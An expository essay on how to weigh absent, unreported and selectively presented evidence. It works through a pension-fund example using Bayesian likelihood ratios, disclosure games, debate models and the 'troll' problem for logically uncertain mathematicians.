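Given these assumptions, failure to find an alternative makes small numbers of alternatives more probable, and so makes the theory more probable. The proof still works if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as one isn't certain that there are. On Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger cite the Higgs particle as a success for this reasoning. Physicists had been fairly sure since the mid-1980s that it existed, because they saw no other way to make particle physics consistent. Experimenters at CERN later found it.

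But the theorem guarantees only some support, perhaps very little. As Dawid and colleagues point out, the failure is also evidence that the problem is too hard for current science, and it may support that explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

The effect on Anna's figures is large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the accounts are so opaque that nobody could find any objection, good or bad, whatever the state of the fund. The silence of ten searchers then favors the fund by only 3 to 1, down from 21 to 1, and the silence of a hundred favors it by only 1.02 to 1. Even a healthy fund should have drawn a few mistaken objections from a hundred people, so if all of them are silent, Anna should be about 98% sure that the accounts are opaque.

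How much support a failed search gives therefore depends on the starting probabilities. The philosopher Tushar Menon has argued that the no alternatives argument is significant only if those probabilities are given implausible values. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary values are reasonable in a successful research field. The field's record seems the right place to check this. If earlier theories in the field also lacked known rivals and later passed their tests, a new theory without known rivals deserves more trust. Anna could similarly check how funds that nobody had criticized turned out.

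Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, describes what makes a search sensitive. He is interested in rival theories that fit the current evidence equally well, and he names four things that affect whether scientists would have found one: how hard it is to think of theories in that area, how willing scientists are to consider alternatives, how many of them there are and how skilled, and how long they have had. His formula is

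P(no rival exists, given that nobody has found one) = 1 ÷ [1 + (1 − s) × (1/p − 1)]

where p is the starting probability that there is no rival, and s is the chance that scientists would have found one if there were. If p is only 0.2 but s is 0.9, the answer is 71%, so a thorough search can outweigh an unpromising start.

The formula has no false-alarm rate because nobody can find a rival that doesn't exist. Anna can use it for sound objections, which can't exist if her view is true. She needs the n-searcher model for objections in general, because people often find unsound objections.

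In some fields, searches are never very sensitive. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer says that researchers who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. He thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. On the Bayesian account, such an absence is weak evidence, like the single searcher's silence. But Brewer's suggestion also helps Anna, since an unexplained silence gives her a reason to find out who has read the accounts.

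### Counterarguments that nobody has reported

Apart from what her colleague told her, Anna might reflect that she will never read most of the large literature on pension finance, and that some of it probably counts against her view. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this the problem of unpossessed evidence, meaning relevant evidence or arguments that the believer does not have. In one of his examples, Sammy believes that free will is compatible with determinism, having read a dozen articles and a couple of books in graduate school. She then notices several dozen titles on the subject in a library, some of which argue against her view.

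In a 2015 paper and his 2019 book *Knowing Our Limits*, Ballantyne gave three arguments that reflecting on this can make a belief unreasonable. In each, he argues that Sammy has a prima facie defeater, which stands unless something cancels it, and that her belief is defeated because she has nothing to cancel it with.

In the meta-defeater argument, Sammy has evidence that a body of evidence she lacks contains a defeater for her view. Ballantyne's key premise is that evidence of a defeater relative to one body of evidence is a prima facie defeater relative to any body of evidence, including her own.

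According to the overlooked defeater argument, the amount she hasn't read gives her reason to think she has very likely missed some defeaters, and having that reason is itself a prima facie defeater.

The doubtful fairness argument compares Sammy's reading to a statistical sample. A sample of evidence is fair if the process that produced it was equally likely to produce any other sample of the same size. Sammy obviously was not equally likely to read every possible set of twelve articles and two books. If she has reason to deny that her sample is fair, or even to suspend judgment about it, she has an undercutting defeater.

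The philosopher Joe Milburn thinks all three arguments fail. Against the meta-defeater argument, he imagines a non-specialist who finds a good reason to give up her view on government deficits, adopts the opposite view, and then finds a good reason to give that up too. Her experience doesn't show that no economist could have good evidence on the question. He also argues that the key premise is incoherent. If something could cancel the defeater, then it defeats nothing relative to some body of evidence, so it isn't a defeater relative to every body of evidence. Ballantyne could perhaps answer that "prima facie" already allows for this, but the deficit example is harder to answer. One could assemble one-sided evidence against almost any claim, true or false, so the existence of such evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

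Milburn responds to the overlooked defeater argument by saying that lacking most of the evidence doesn't make it likely that the unseen evidence contains a defeater. For example, a philosopher named Isa knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease, although she has seen very little of the research. Nearly everyone has seen only a small part of the evidence on nearly everything, whether or not the rest would undermine their beliefs. We therefore can't use missing evidence to pick out the people who are wrong, just as we can't use having a digestive system to pick out the people who are likely to get heart disease.

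Isa also benefits from a failed search, since many researchers have studied smoking and she would very probably have heard if they had overturned the link. Sammy can't say the same, because she can see books on the shelf that argue against her view. But she may still have little reason to change her mind. Suppose there are thirty such books, and that each has a 30% chance of containing an argument she can't answer if she is wrong and a 5% chance if she is right. Then at least one book almost certainly contains such an argument if she is wrong, but there is also a 79% chance of this if she is right. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. So Ballantyne may be correct that she has very likely missed something, but this would lower her confidence from 80% to no less than 76%.

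Milburn doubts that a fair sample is worth having. Statisticians want random samples because they tend to have the same mix of features as the population, but Sammy wants a selection that supports the same conclusion as all the evidence together, and a single decisive argument can outweigh many weak ones. She would do better with twelve classic articles and two classic books, recommended by specialists on both sides, than with the same number drawn at random. This seems right, though it doesn't help someone whose reading was chosen by one side.

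### Critics worth taking seriously

Milburn still thinks unpossessed evidence is a serious problem for controversial beliefs, and he offers his own argument. In his example, Pat, a precocious sixteen-year-old, spends months studying a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner and becomes a convinced behaviorist. Then she hears that Noam Chomsky has attacked Skinner's views and persuaded some psychologists and linguists, but she doesn't know what he said.

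Milburn calls someone a respectable inquirer if they have a reasonable chance of interpreting their evidence correctly and so being right, even if they are not as well placed as Pat. If Pat knows that a respectable inquirer has evidence she lacks, and that the inquirer thinks it justifies doubting behaviorism, she has a defeater for believing behaviorism outright. For Milburn, believing something outright means taking it for granted in all one's reasoning. If Pat believed behaviorism outright, she would be entitled to argue that since it is true, Chomsky's evidence must be misleading and she can ignore it. One can reason this way about a Victorian book that claims the earth is flat, but reasoning this way about Chomsky would deny that he is worth listening to. To keep her belief, Pat needs a reason that doesn't come from Skinner's case, such as a reliable expert's word that Chomsky's arguments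 fail.

Milburn's distinction accounts for some critics being more informative than others, but not for how many critics there are. If hundreds of respectable economists study a subject, some will object to any position, including the correct one. Hearing that one of them objects to yours might then have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Milburn could reply that you shouldn't have taken a position on such a subject for granted in the first place. That is often true, but it means your confidence was unreasonable before you heard the objection.

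Ballantyne goes further and worries about objections that nobody has made. In *Knowing Our Limits*, a review of Ballantyne's book, Fantl (2020) explains that the absence of a devastating objection to some belief can seem a historical accident. But calling it an accident requires a good reason to think that such an objection was within reach, since a failed search may show that it wasn't. Jellema (2024) sets a similar test for criminal trials in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, arguing that jurors should not consider guilt proven if they have good reasons to believe that there are plausible scenarios nobody has thought of.

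Fantl also objects that Ballantyne pays too little attention to the strength of a person's total evidence. If someone shows you a trick proof that 2 equals 1, you can be sure it contains a mistake even if you can't find it. Fantl is optimistic that some controversial beliefs are secure in the same way.

Milburn would say that Pat can't use Skinner's arguments to dismiss Chomsky's. By Bayes' rule, each of them is partly right. Pat's reasons for behaviorism belong in her starting odds. If those are 10,000 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 6 still leaves her at about 1,667 to 1. But she can't use the same reasons again to argue that the ratio must be 1. Few people have odds of 10,000 to 1 on a controversial question, so Fantl's defense will work less often for politics than for arithmetic.

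### Evidence one should have had

Some philosophers think that evidence you don't have can matter even if you have no idea it exists. The usual examples come from Gilbert Harman's book *Thought* (1973). In one, Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. The leader's associates, fearing a coup, have announced on television that he survived. Everyone around Jill has heard the denial, but she hasn't. In another, you correctly believe that your friend Donald is in Italy. He wants you to think he is in California, so he has had someone mail you letters from there, which are sitting unopened in your pile of mail. Harman thought that Jill doesn't know the leader was assassinated, and that you don't know Donald is in Italy.

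Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, points out that Harman regarded these as Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief that still falls short of knowledge. On that view, Jill is justified in believing the report but doesn't know that it is true. Goldberg argues that this position is not viable, so either the denials don't affect Jill's knowledge, and we have to explain why so many people feel that she doesn't know, or they remove her knowledge by removing her justification.

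Madison, in *On Social Defeat*, thinks that ordinary epistemology can explain the cases without a special kind of defeater that comes from a person's social surroundings. Goldberg argues that evidence you should have had can reduce your justification, which philosophers call normative defeat. Other people rely on us for information and are sometimes entitled to expect that we have looked at certain evidence. If Anna were a trustee of the pension fund, for example, its members could expect her to read the actuarial journals.

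In *The No Defeater Clause*, Graf (2025) uses an unopened letter to show how such expectations might vary. You may be required to know what is in a letter on your own desk. You could read a letter on a colleague's desk but don't have to, and you can't read one that is still at the post office.

Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, criticizes the principle Goldberg built on this idea. According to the principle, your belief can be no more justified than your actual evidence makes it, and no more justified than it would be if you also had the evidence you should have had. Benton objects that if justification is a matter of probability, an unread document can't already have lowered your justification, because then reading it would have no further effect. This fits the rule that a credence must equal the average of the credences that might replace it. If you have no idea whether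 an unread letter supports or undermines your belief, its existence gives you no reason to raise or lower your credence.

He also questions where the "should" comes from. People can reasonably expect a professor to return a referee's report within a week because she always has, but she breaks no rule if she takes longer. We also tell people who assert something false that they should have known better, even when they could not have found any evidence. A teacher who miscounts her class by one can still know that she has enough handouts, although she should have known the right number.

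His last objection is that the theory may be circular. Suppose you are in a pub with Blake when your phone receives a text, which you haven't read, saying that he is in the park. If you had only a note from Blake about his plans, the unread text might well weaken your justification for thinking he is in the pub. But he is sitting next to you, so you still know where he is despite the text. Whether the text is a defeater seems to depend on whether you already know where Blake is, so we can't use defeaters to explain why you do or don't know.

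Goldberg's principle may still be a good guide to how far other people should rely on Anna. If she is a trustee who has skipped the journals, the members have reason to discount her assurances. But she can adjust her own credence only for what she knows about her situation, not for an article she has never heard of. She does know that critics publish in journals she doesn't read and that she would probably not have heard from them.

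## Correcting for a speaker who chose the argument

Anna's colleague may have mentioned the objection because he had seen it, or he may want the town to close the fund and so repeat anything that makes it look bad. In the second case, Anna has filtered evidence, which is evidence someone selected for the side it supports. What he tells her may be true, but she shouldn't react as if she had come across it by chance.

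### The hired arguer

In *The Bottom Line* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Various signs help indicate which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on a box with a diamond than on an empty box. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B makes the higher offer. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favors B and none that favors A.

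The arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were, so the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. Who paid more could be slightly informative, because owners might bid higher if they think there is a good case for their box, or if they worry that there isn't. A curious person who listed all the signs before concluding that B was 85% likely to hold the diamond would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

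But the listener has also heard some true statements, such as that box B has a blue stamp. In a follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky argues that she should take account of the fact that this speaker chose to tell her about the stamp, and not just of the stamp. He gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with even odds between the two. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The listener can't tell what to believe until she knows how the speaker picked those flips:

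| How the speaker chose what to report | Chance that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|
| Decided on flips 4, 6 and 9 before tossing the coin | 89% |
| Names three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Names every head | 6% |

In the top row, each head favors a heads-biased coin by 2 to 1, so three heads favor it by 8 to 1. In the bottom row, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the report favors a tails-biased coin by 16 to 1. The middle row is close to even because a tails-biased coin still gives at least three heads 70% of the time.

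The Monty Hall puzzle works the same way. You pick one of three doors, hoping to find money behind it, and the host opens another door with nothing behind it. If he always opens an empty door that you didn't pick, you should switch to the remaining one. If he opens a door only when you have already picked the money, you should keep your first choice.

### Ten facts and an opponent

Suppose ten facts bear on Anna's pension fund, such as its investment returns and its members' ages, and anyone can check them. Each fact independently has a 60% chance of favoring her view if the fund is fine and a 40% chance if it will fail. A fact that doesn't favor her view counts against it.

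If someone draws one fact at random and it is unfavorable, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and her credence that the fund is fine should fall from 80% to 73%. Suppose instead that an opponent of the fund knows all ten facts, looks for an unfavorable one and shows it to her. She learns only that at least one of the ten is unfavorable. The formula for several searchers in the previous section gives the chance of that as 1 − 0.4^10 = 99.99% if the fund will fail and 1 − 0.6^10 = 99.4% if it is fine. The ratio is about 1.006, so she should stay at 80%, even if the same fact would have moved her to 73% had she drawn it at random.

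The opponent can't show her facts that don't exist, however, so she can learn a lot from how many there are.

| What Anna learns | Chance if the fund will fail | Chance if the fund is fine | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent can show at least one unfavorable fact | 99.99% | 99.4% | 1.006 | 80% |
| At least three | 98.8% | 83.3% | 1.2 | 77% |
| At least six | 63.3% | 16.6% | 3.8 | 51% |
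| At least eight | 16.7% | 1.2% | 13.6 | 23% |

Anna should drop from 80% to 51% after hearing six unfavorable facts from an opponent. If she took the facts at face value, she would raise 1.5 to the sixth power, get a ratio of 11.4, and drop to 26%, which would be a serious mistake. It would also be a serious mistake to ignore them because of their source and stay at 80%.

The words "at least" matter too. Suppose the opponent has plenty of time and shows her every unfavorable fact he has, stopping at six. Then the other four must be favorable, and the ratio against the fund is only 2.25. If he stops at three, the other seven are favorable, and the evidence supports the fund by about 5 to 1. Her credence should then rise to 95%, even though she has heard only three true facts against the fund.

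People can easily misuse this reasoning to dismiss any argument they dislike. Yudkowsky warns that people who are annoyed by a contrary argument have usually followed the dispute for a while and already know the best points on their own side. They have no reason to imagine favorable facts that the opponent left out. In the ten-fact example, if Anna already knows the other nine facts, an unfavorable tenth still counts at its full ratio of 1.5, however biased the person who tells her about it.

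### When silence counts against the speaker

Economists study this kind of inference in disclosure games, in which one person chooses what to reveal and another decides what to conclude. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) described a salesman who has several pieces of information about a product and earns more commission the more a buyer purchases. He can hide any of the information but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, when both act in their own interest and the buyer understands the salesman's motives, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer.

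Suppose an auditor privately rates pension funds from 1 to 5, each rating is equally common, and each fund's trustees decide whether to publish theirs. If nobody published, the public would assume an average rating of 3, so trustees with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The remaining funds would then average 2, so trustees with a 3 would publish as well. That would leave an average of 1.5, so trustees with a 2 would also publish. The public can therefore assume that any fund whose rating is unpublished has a 1.

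Milgrom's proof is more general. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will hide something only if the buyer then thinks at least as well of the product as she would if she knew everything. But a buyer who understands his strategy is right on average. She can't overestimate some products without underestimating others, and the salesman would reveal everything rather than let her underestimate a product. So he can't gain by hiding anything.

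This suggests that if an objection to the fund has appeared and the trustees haven't answered it, Anna should assume that they have no answer. She should first check that she could verify an answer and that the trustees would lose nothing by giving it. She also has to know what they want her to believe and that they have the relevant information. Milgrom points out that this last assumption is strong, because in effect it lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

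Suppose an independent audit would clear 90% of healthy funds and 30% of failing ones, and trustees publish only good results. If Anna knows that an audit took place, she can infer from the trustees' silence that the fund did not pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7, and her credence that the fund is healthy falls from 80% to 36%. If there is only a 50% chance that the trustees ordered an audit, they may be silent because they have no result to publish. They would be silent 85% of the time if the fund is failing and 55% of the time if it is healthy. The ratio is then about 1.5, and her credence falls only to 72%.

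Disclosure can also be costly, for example if it helps competitors or invites a lawsuit. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models a speaker who knows this cost and a listener who can only guess at it. In the model, speakers disclose more when the cost is lower and when the thing in question is more uncertain. A positive cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure, especially if extreme outcomes are fairly common. The trustees' silence should therefore worry Anna more if the answer matters a lot and they could have given it in a short letter.

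The theory also assumes that listeners draw the right conclusion from silence, and many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of the game. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told. A sender with unfavorable information can benefit from withholding it from such receivers.

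The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in 2019 that if listeners read silence as defeat, both sides of a dispute have a reason to go on arguing forever. He suggested that people build a reputation for speaking only when they have something new to add, so that others will take their silence to mean they have already made their case.

### Why a poor argument can backfire

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman shows his best ones, and the buyer assumes that everything he left out is no better than the worst fact he showed. If even the best facts are poor, the buyer should think less of the product than before the salesman spoke.

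In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested whether people reason like this. In their game, two contestants see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that a judge can't see. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each may show the judge one stick. The experimenters first asked 723 people which stick they expected each contestant to show, and then had them act as the judge.

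About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw a weak one, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their judgments moved against that contestant, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants averaged 50.1.

The correct adjustment is surprisingly large. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any length from 1 to 9 inches. If the contestant picked the 6-inch stick at random, the chance that the average of all five exceeds 5 inches is 58%. If the 6-inch stick is the longest, the other four would have to average more than 4.75 inches without any of them exceeding 6, and the chance is only about 4%. So the people who expected the contestant to pick the longest stick adjusted in the right direction, but by much less than they should have if they were sure of that expectation.

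Barnett and colleagues found that a model of listeners who reason about the speaker's motives fitted people's answers better than models of listeners who just compare evidence with a fixed standard, but the advantage was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. They also measured people's expectations instead of manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The name "weak evidence effect" comes from earlier experiments by the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman. Brown University (2011) described one in which people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for such cars gave lower estimates than those who read nothing about it, although other people rated the bill as evidence for that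 outcome. The effect also appeared when money was at stake. People could take $10 for certain or a bet that paid $30 if, for instance, Republicans won the House in 2010. Those who had just read mildly encouraging news for the Republicans were less willing to bet on them.

These psychologists thought instead that people who read about a weak cause concentrate on it and forget the other ways the outcome could come about. According to their abstract, which the online post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reproduces, one of their five experiments ruled out the explanation that people had inferred the absence of stronger evidence. Both explanations could be correct for different situations, since nobody in the car example was trying to win an argument. Only Barnett's gives Anna a good reason to change her mind, because it would be a mistake for her to forget the fund's large problems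 after hearing of a small one.

How much a weak argument should backfire depends on how many arguments the speaker had to choose from. *Biased information as anti-information*, a page by the writer Gwern Branwen, treats the arguments a speaker leaves out as censored data, meaning data that are missing because of their value. In a numerical example from an online chat quoted there, the quality of each argument varies around an average of 1.05 if the speaker's claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. The speaker presents four arguments, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. Suppose he is arguing that Anna's fund will fail:

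| Where the four arguments came from | Likelihood ratio | Anna's new credence that the fund is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Four picked at random | 2.3 | 63% |
| The best four of six | 1.29 | 76% |
| The best four of ten | 0.40 | 91% |

All four arguments are above average on either hypothesis. But if he had ten to choose from, the other six all scored below 1.07, which would be quite unlikely if he were right.

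The "backfire effect", in which corrections supposedly make people more certain of false political beliefs, has mostly failed to replicate. In experiments by Wood and Porter, quoted on the same page, more than 10,100 people read about 52 issues, and no correction backfired. These results don't refute this model, which might seem to explain the effect, because a factual correction in a news story isn't an advocate's best effort. They do suggest that Anna should be suspicious if most arguments against her views make her surer of them.

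Comparing an argument only with other arguments of its kind can mislead. On Econlib, Caplan recommended asking whether a new article in favor of a claim is stronger or weaker than one would have expected, and lowering one's confidence in the claim if it is weaker. A reader, Peter Gerdes, replied that a study could be weaker than most studies and still support its conclusion, if one hadn't expected a study at all. Anna likewise updates twice. Suppose the news that the journal has published an objection has a ratio of 2 and takes her from 80% to 67%. She then reads the objection and finds it weaker than the journal's usual standard, and this finding has a ratio of, say, 0.6. Her credence rises only to 77%. It would end up above 80% only if reading the objection reassured her more than hearing of it had worried her.

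Gerdes also doubted that people on social media present their best case, since what they post has more to do with their standing among their friends. A deeper problem is that people often argue badly for beliefs they hold on good grounds. A clerk in the pension office may have noticed that the trustees keep postponing their meetings with the auditors. He can't say so publicly, and he may think nobody would count it as an argument anyway, so he writes to the local paper with a muddled point about birth rates that he read somewhere. Anna would be wrong to conclude from his letter that the case against the fund is weak, because the letter leaves out his real evidence. She would do better to ask him what first made him worry about the fund.

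A weak argument therefore counts against its conclusion only if the speaker would have known any stronger ones, could have used them, and wanted to persuade this audience. A lawyer at a trial usually meets these conditions, unlike the clerk.

### Replies when there isn't time for everything

The same reasoning applies to replies. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing in a public debate that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent has just proved that it has got worse in Bangkok. The students have equally good proof that it has improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but time to mention only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels.

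Whether schools in Manila are better is no more relevant to the world's capitals in general than whether schools in Cairo are better. Some students may have assumed that neighboring cities resemble each other, so the experimenters also tried a question about which of two television channels was better. An expert had compared the channels separately for each weekday, and the opponent had just cited Tuesday's report. Of 58 students, 69% thought Wednesday's report would be a better reply than Thursday's.

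Glazer and Rubinstein showed that a sensible listener might treat replies in this way, though one could call it a fallacy. In their model, five equally important facts each favor one of two debaters, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. The debaters know all five facts and can't lie, but each can mention only facts that favor their own side. The listener has time for just two facts in total, so she will sometimes side with the wrong debater. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that gives the fewest errors over the 32 possible combinations.

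If one debater speaks alone and wins by citing any two favorable facts, the listener errs in 10 cases. She can cut this to four by requiring both facts to come from the group 1, 2 and 3, or both from the group 4 and 5. If the two debaters each cite a fact at the same time, the best rule gives the equivalent of five errors. The best result, three errors, comes from letting one debater cite a fact and the other reply, with a rule like this:

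| First debater cites | Replies that win for the second debater |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Neither fact 1 nor fact 3 is a good reply to the other, although all the facts matter equally. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule has this odd feature. It makes sense once the listener considers what else the second debater could have said. Suppose the first debater cites fact 1. If the reply is fact 2, the chance that the first debater is right is only 20%. If the reply is fact 3, the second debater evidently couldn't cite fact 2, and the chance is 75%. If the reply is fact 4 or 5, the second debater couldn't cite fact 2 or 3, so the first debater has at least three facts and is certainly right.

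If Anna's trustees answer an objection about the fund's rate of return by pointing out that its members are young, she should similarly suspect that they have no good answer to the objection.

The model doesn't show that people's instincts about nearby cities are a good way to run a debate. Real listeners can't memorize a table of permitted replies, so they rely on categories they already have. With two cities in the Far East and three elsewhere, the natural rule requires a reply to come from the same group as the argument it answers. According to Glazer and Rubinstein, the listener makes seven errors under this rule, compared with four if she hears only one debater and requires two cities from the same group.

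Another form of debate produces no errors. The first debater lists three facts that he says favor him, and the second wins if he can prove that one of them doesn't. The listener needs to check at most one fact. This works because the first debater has to commit to specific claims, so the second knows which claims to attack.

### Making speakers pay for being wrong

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model of debate, speakers cannot lie, and they lose nothing by speaking. Outside the model, people can usually make doubtful claims and frivolous objections without losing anything, but penalties can change that. Suppose a critic wins $1,000 if his objection holds up and loses $3,000 if it doesn't. If he cares only about the money, he will object only when he is more than 75% sure it will hold up.

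Carré, Gabriel and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts*, designed SPRIG, a scheme that applies this idea to mathematical proofs. A mathematician publishes a proof outline, which lists smaller statements that together imply the result. Anyone who doubts a step can ask for more detail, and the author must then break it into smaller steps. Challengers can question those steps too. If the dispute continues, the steps eventually become small enough for a computer to check, which settles it. Stakes, fees and bounties discourage authors from publishing faulty proofs and challengers from asking for trivial details. A program on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single institution controls, handles the payments, so participants can stay anonymous.

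A vague claim that a proof has a gap would accomplish little under such rules. But in the dispute over the abc conjecture, the critics pointed to a specific step, and Mochizuki would have had to fill it in or lose his stake.

However, penalties make silence less informative. Suppose that without penalties, critics object to 90% of faulty proofs and 60% of correct ones. An objection is then only 1.5 times as likely if the proof is faulty, while silence is 4 times as likely if it is correct. With penalties, critics might object to 50% of faulty proofs and 5% of correct ones. An objection would then be 10 times as likely if the proof is faulty, but silence would be only 1.9 times as likely if it is correct, because many critics with real doubts would keep them to themselves. A bounty can persuade some of these critics to object if it is large enough to cover both the work of finding the flaw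 and the risk of being wrong.

Such a scheme also needs a way to settle the dispute. No computer can check whether Anna's fund will still be paying pensions in 2060, and few critics would leave $3,000 on deposit until then. But if the journal's objection depends on a sum in the accounts, its author could stake money on that sum today.

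## Dealing with a source that never runs out of arguments

The opponent who showed Anna unfavorable facts about the pension fund had only ten facts to choose from, so she could learn something from how many unfavorable ones he found. Some speakers have no such limit. A columnist can print a new argument every week for decades, and mathematics contains infinitely many theorems. Someone who chooses which arguments or theorems a listener sees, and in what order, may be able to push her belief wherever they like without saying anything false.

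Most of the exact results on this problem concern mathematical statements. A proof makes a statement certain, so if the listener goes wrong, the error must come from how the source selected what to prove.

### Steering a mathematician with true theorems

The AI researcher Abram Demski imagined a mathematician who has a credence in every statement of arithmetic, and a "troll" who shows her proofs one at a time. Like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, the troll says only true things. The simplest version of the result, which is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant, makes four assumptions about the mathematician:

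- A computer program could calculate her credences.
- Her credences respect simple logic, so that her credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, for example.
- She never gives a provable statement a credence of zero.
- When she sees a proof, she updates by Bayes' rule on the statement it proves, and ignores the fact that the troll picked it.

Suppose she is 80% sure of a conjecture, C, that nobody has proved or refuted. The troll looks for a theorem, T, that she hasn't recognized as a theorem and would think only 50% likely if C were true. Her credences might look like this:

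| | C is true | C is false |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 40% | 10% |
| T is false | 40% | 10% |

The troll now proves "if C, then T". This is trivially correct, because T is true whether or not C is. It rules out only the case in which C is true and T is false. That leaves 40% for C and 20% against it, so her odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, and her credence falls from 80% to 67%. A second theorem of this kind lowers her credence to 50%, a third to 33%, and a tenth to 0.4%. To raise it again, the troll finds theorems that she would doubt if C were false and proves "if C is false, then T" for each, which doubles her odds every time.

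Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in mathematics, implies that one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. People who find this incredible may come to doubt the axiom.

The troll never runs out of suitable theorems. If he ran out, the mathematician's credences on the assumption that C is true would be above 50% for every theorem and below 50% for every refutable statement. A program could then separate the provable statements from the refutable ones by calculating those credences, but logicians have proved that no program can do this for arithmetic.

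The trick depends on the troll not proving T itself. If he proved it, she could cross out the bottom row of the table. That would leave 40% for C and 10% against it, so her confidence in C would return to 80%.

Demski had hoped to solve the problem by having the mathematician update on the fact that a statement is provable, rather than on the statement itself. But as he recounts in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, if she thinks that a statement C might be provable and might be refutable, the troll can still push her credence in C as close to 0 or 1 as he likes. For some statements that no proof will ever settle, the troll can make her credence rise and fall forever. He can also make her nearly certain of a statement that she will later see refuted.

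Demski worried less about trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by reading proofs in an unlucky order. Another researcher told him that the mathematician's mistake is to ignore where her information comes from. If she knew that the troll would find another such theorem whether or not C was true, the next one would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Demski thought this was promising but had not found a good way to model it.

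### Adding an opponent

A reader of Demski's result suggested that the mathematician's credence would at least stay within a range if somebody always answered the troll with a theorem that pushed the other way. That works if the two sides' arguments are equally strong, but they may not be.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which is about estimating quantities from arguments that fall short of proof, gives an example of two-sided debate going wrong. In a simplified version, the surplus of Anna's fund is the sum of 300 entries. A hundred are gains of $2 million and the other 200 are losses of $1 million, so the true surplus is zero. Anna counts every entry she hasn't seen as zero, which is right on average. A supporter of the fund and a critic take turns showing her one entry at a time, with the supporter choosing gains and the critic choosing losses. After 50 turns each,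 she has seen $100 million of gains and $50 million of losses, so she estimates a surplus of $50 million. After 100 turns each, her estimate is $100 million. The critic can bring the estimate back down only after the supporter runs out of gains.

In the original example, the list is infinite, with later entries counting for less. The supporter never runs out of arguments, and the estimate grows without limit even though the true total is finite. Knowing that the answer must lie between, say, −1 and 1 doesn't help, because in some cases well-chosen arguments can swing the estimate between those extremes forever.

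Anna could avoid the error if she knew that gains were twice as large as losses but half as common. After 50 turns each, she could work out that the unseen entries included 50 gains and 150 losses, which add up to minus $50 million. So the debate misleads her only if she ignores how the debaters choose their entries. The problem seems to be limited to badly behaved quantities, such as infinite sums whose totals are finite only because large gains and losses cancel out.

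*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) lists cherry-picked arguments as an open challenge. It discusses penalizing an argument for every computation it includes. This would favor short explanations over long lists of individual values and so help people search for good arguments, but it would not stop cherry-picked ones from misleading them.

### Eisenstat's untrollable mathematician

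Sam Eisenstat found a way for a mathematician to keep using Bayes' rule without letting the troll control her beliefs. The mathematician imagines that Nature draws statements from an urn and announces each one as true. Every statement has a fixed, nonzero chance of being drawn. If a statement contradicts earlier announcements in a way that simple logic can detect, Nature puts it back and draws again. The mathematician's credence in C is the chance that Nature will eventually announce C.

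When the troll proves a theorem T, the mathematician treats it as Nature's next announcement. If it is the seventh, she updates on the fact that T was announced seventh, as well as on T itself.

Suppose C and its negation each have a 1% chance of coming up in a single draw. No matter how many awkward theorems the troll has shown her, the chance that Nature announces C next is still at least 1%, and the same is true of C's negation. Her credence in C must therefore stay between 1% and 99% until something settles the question.

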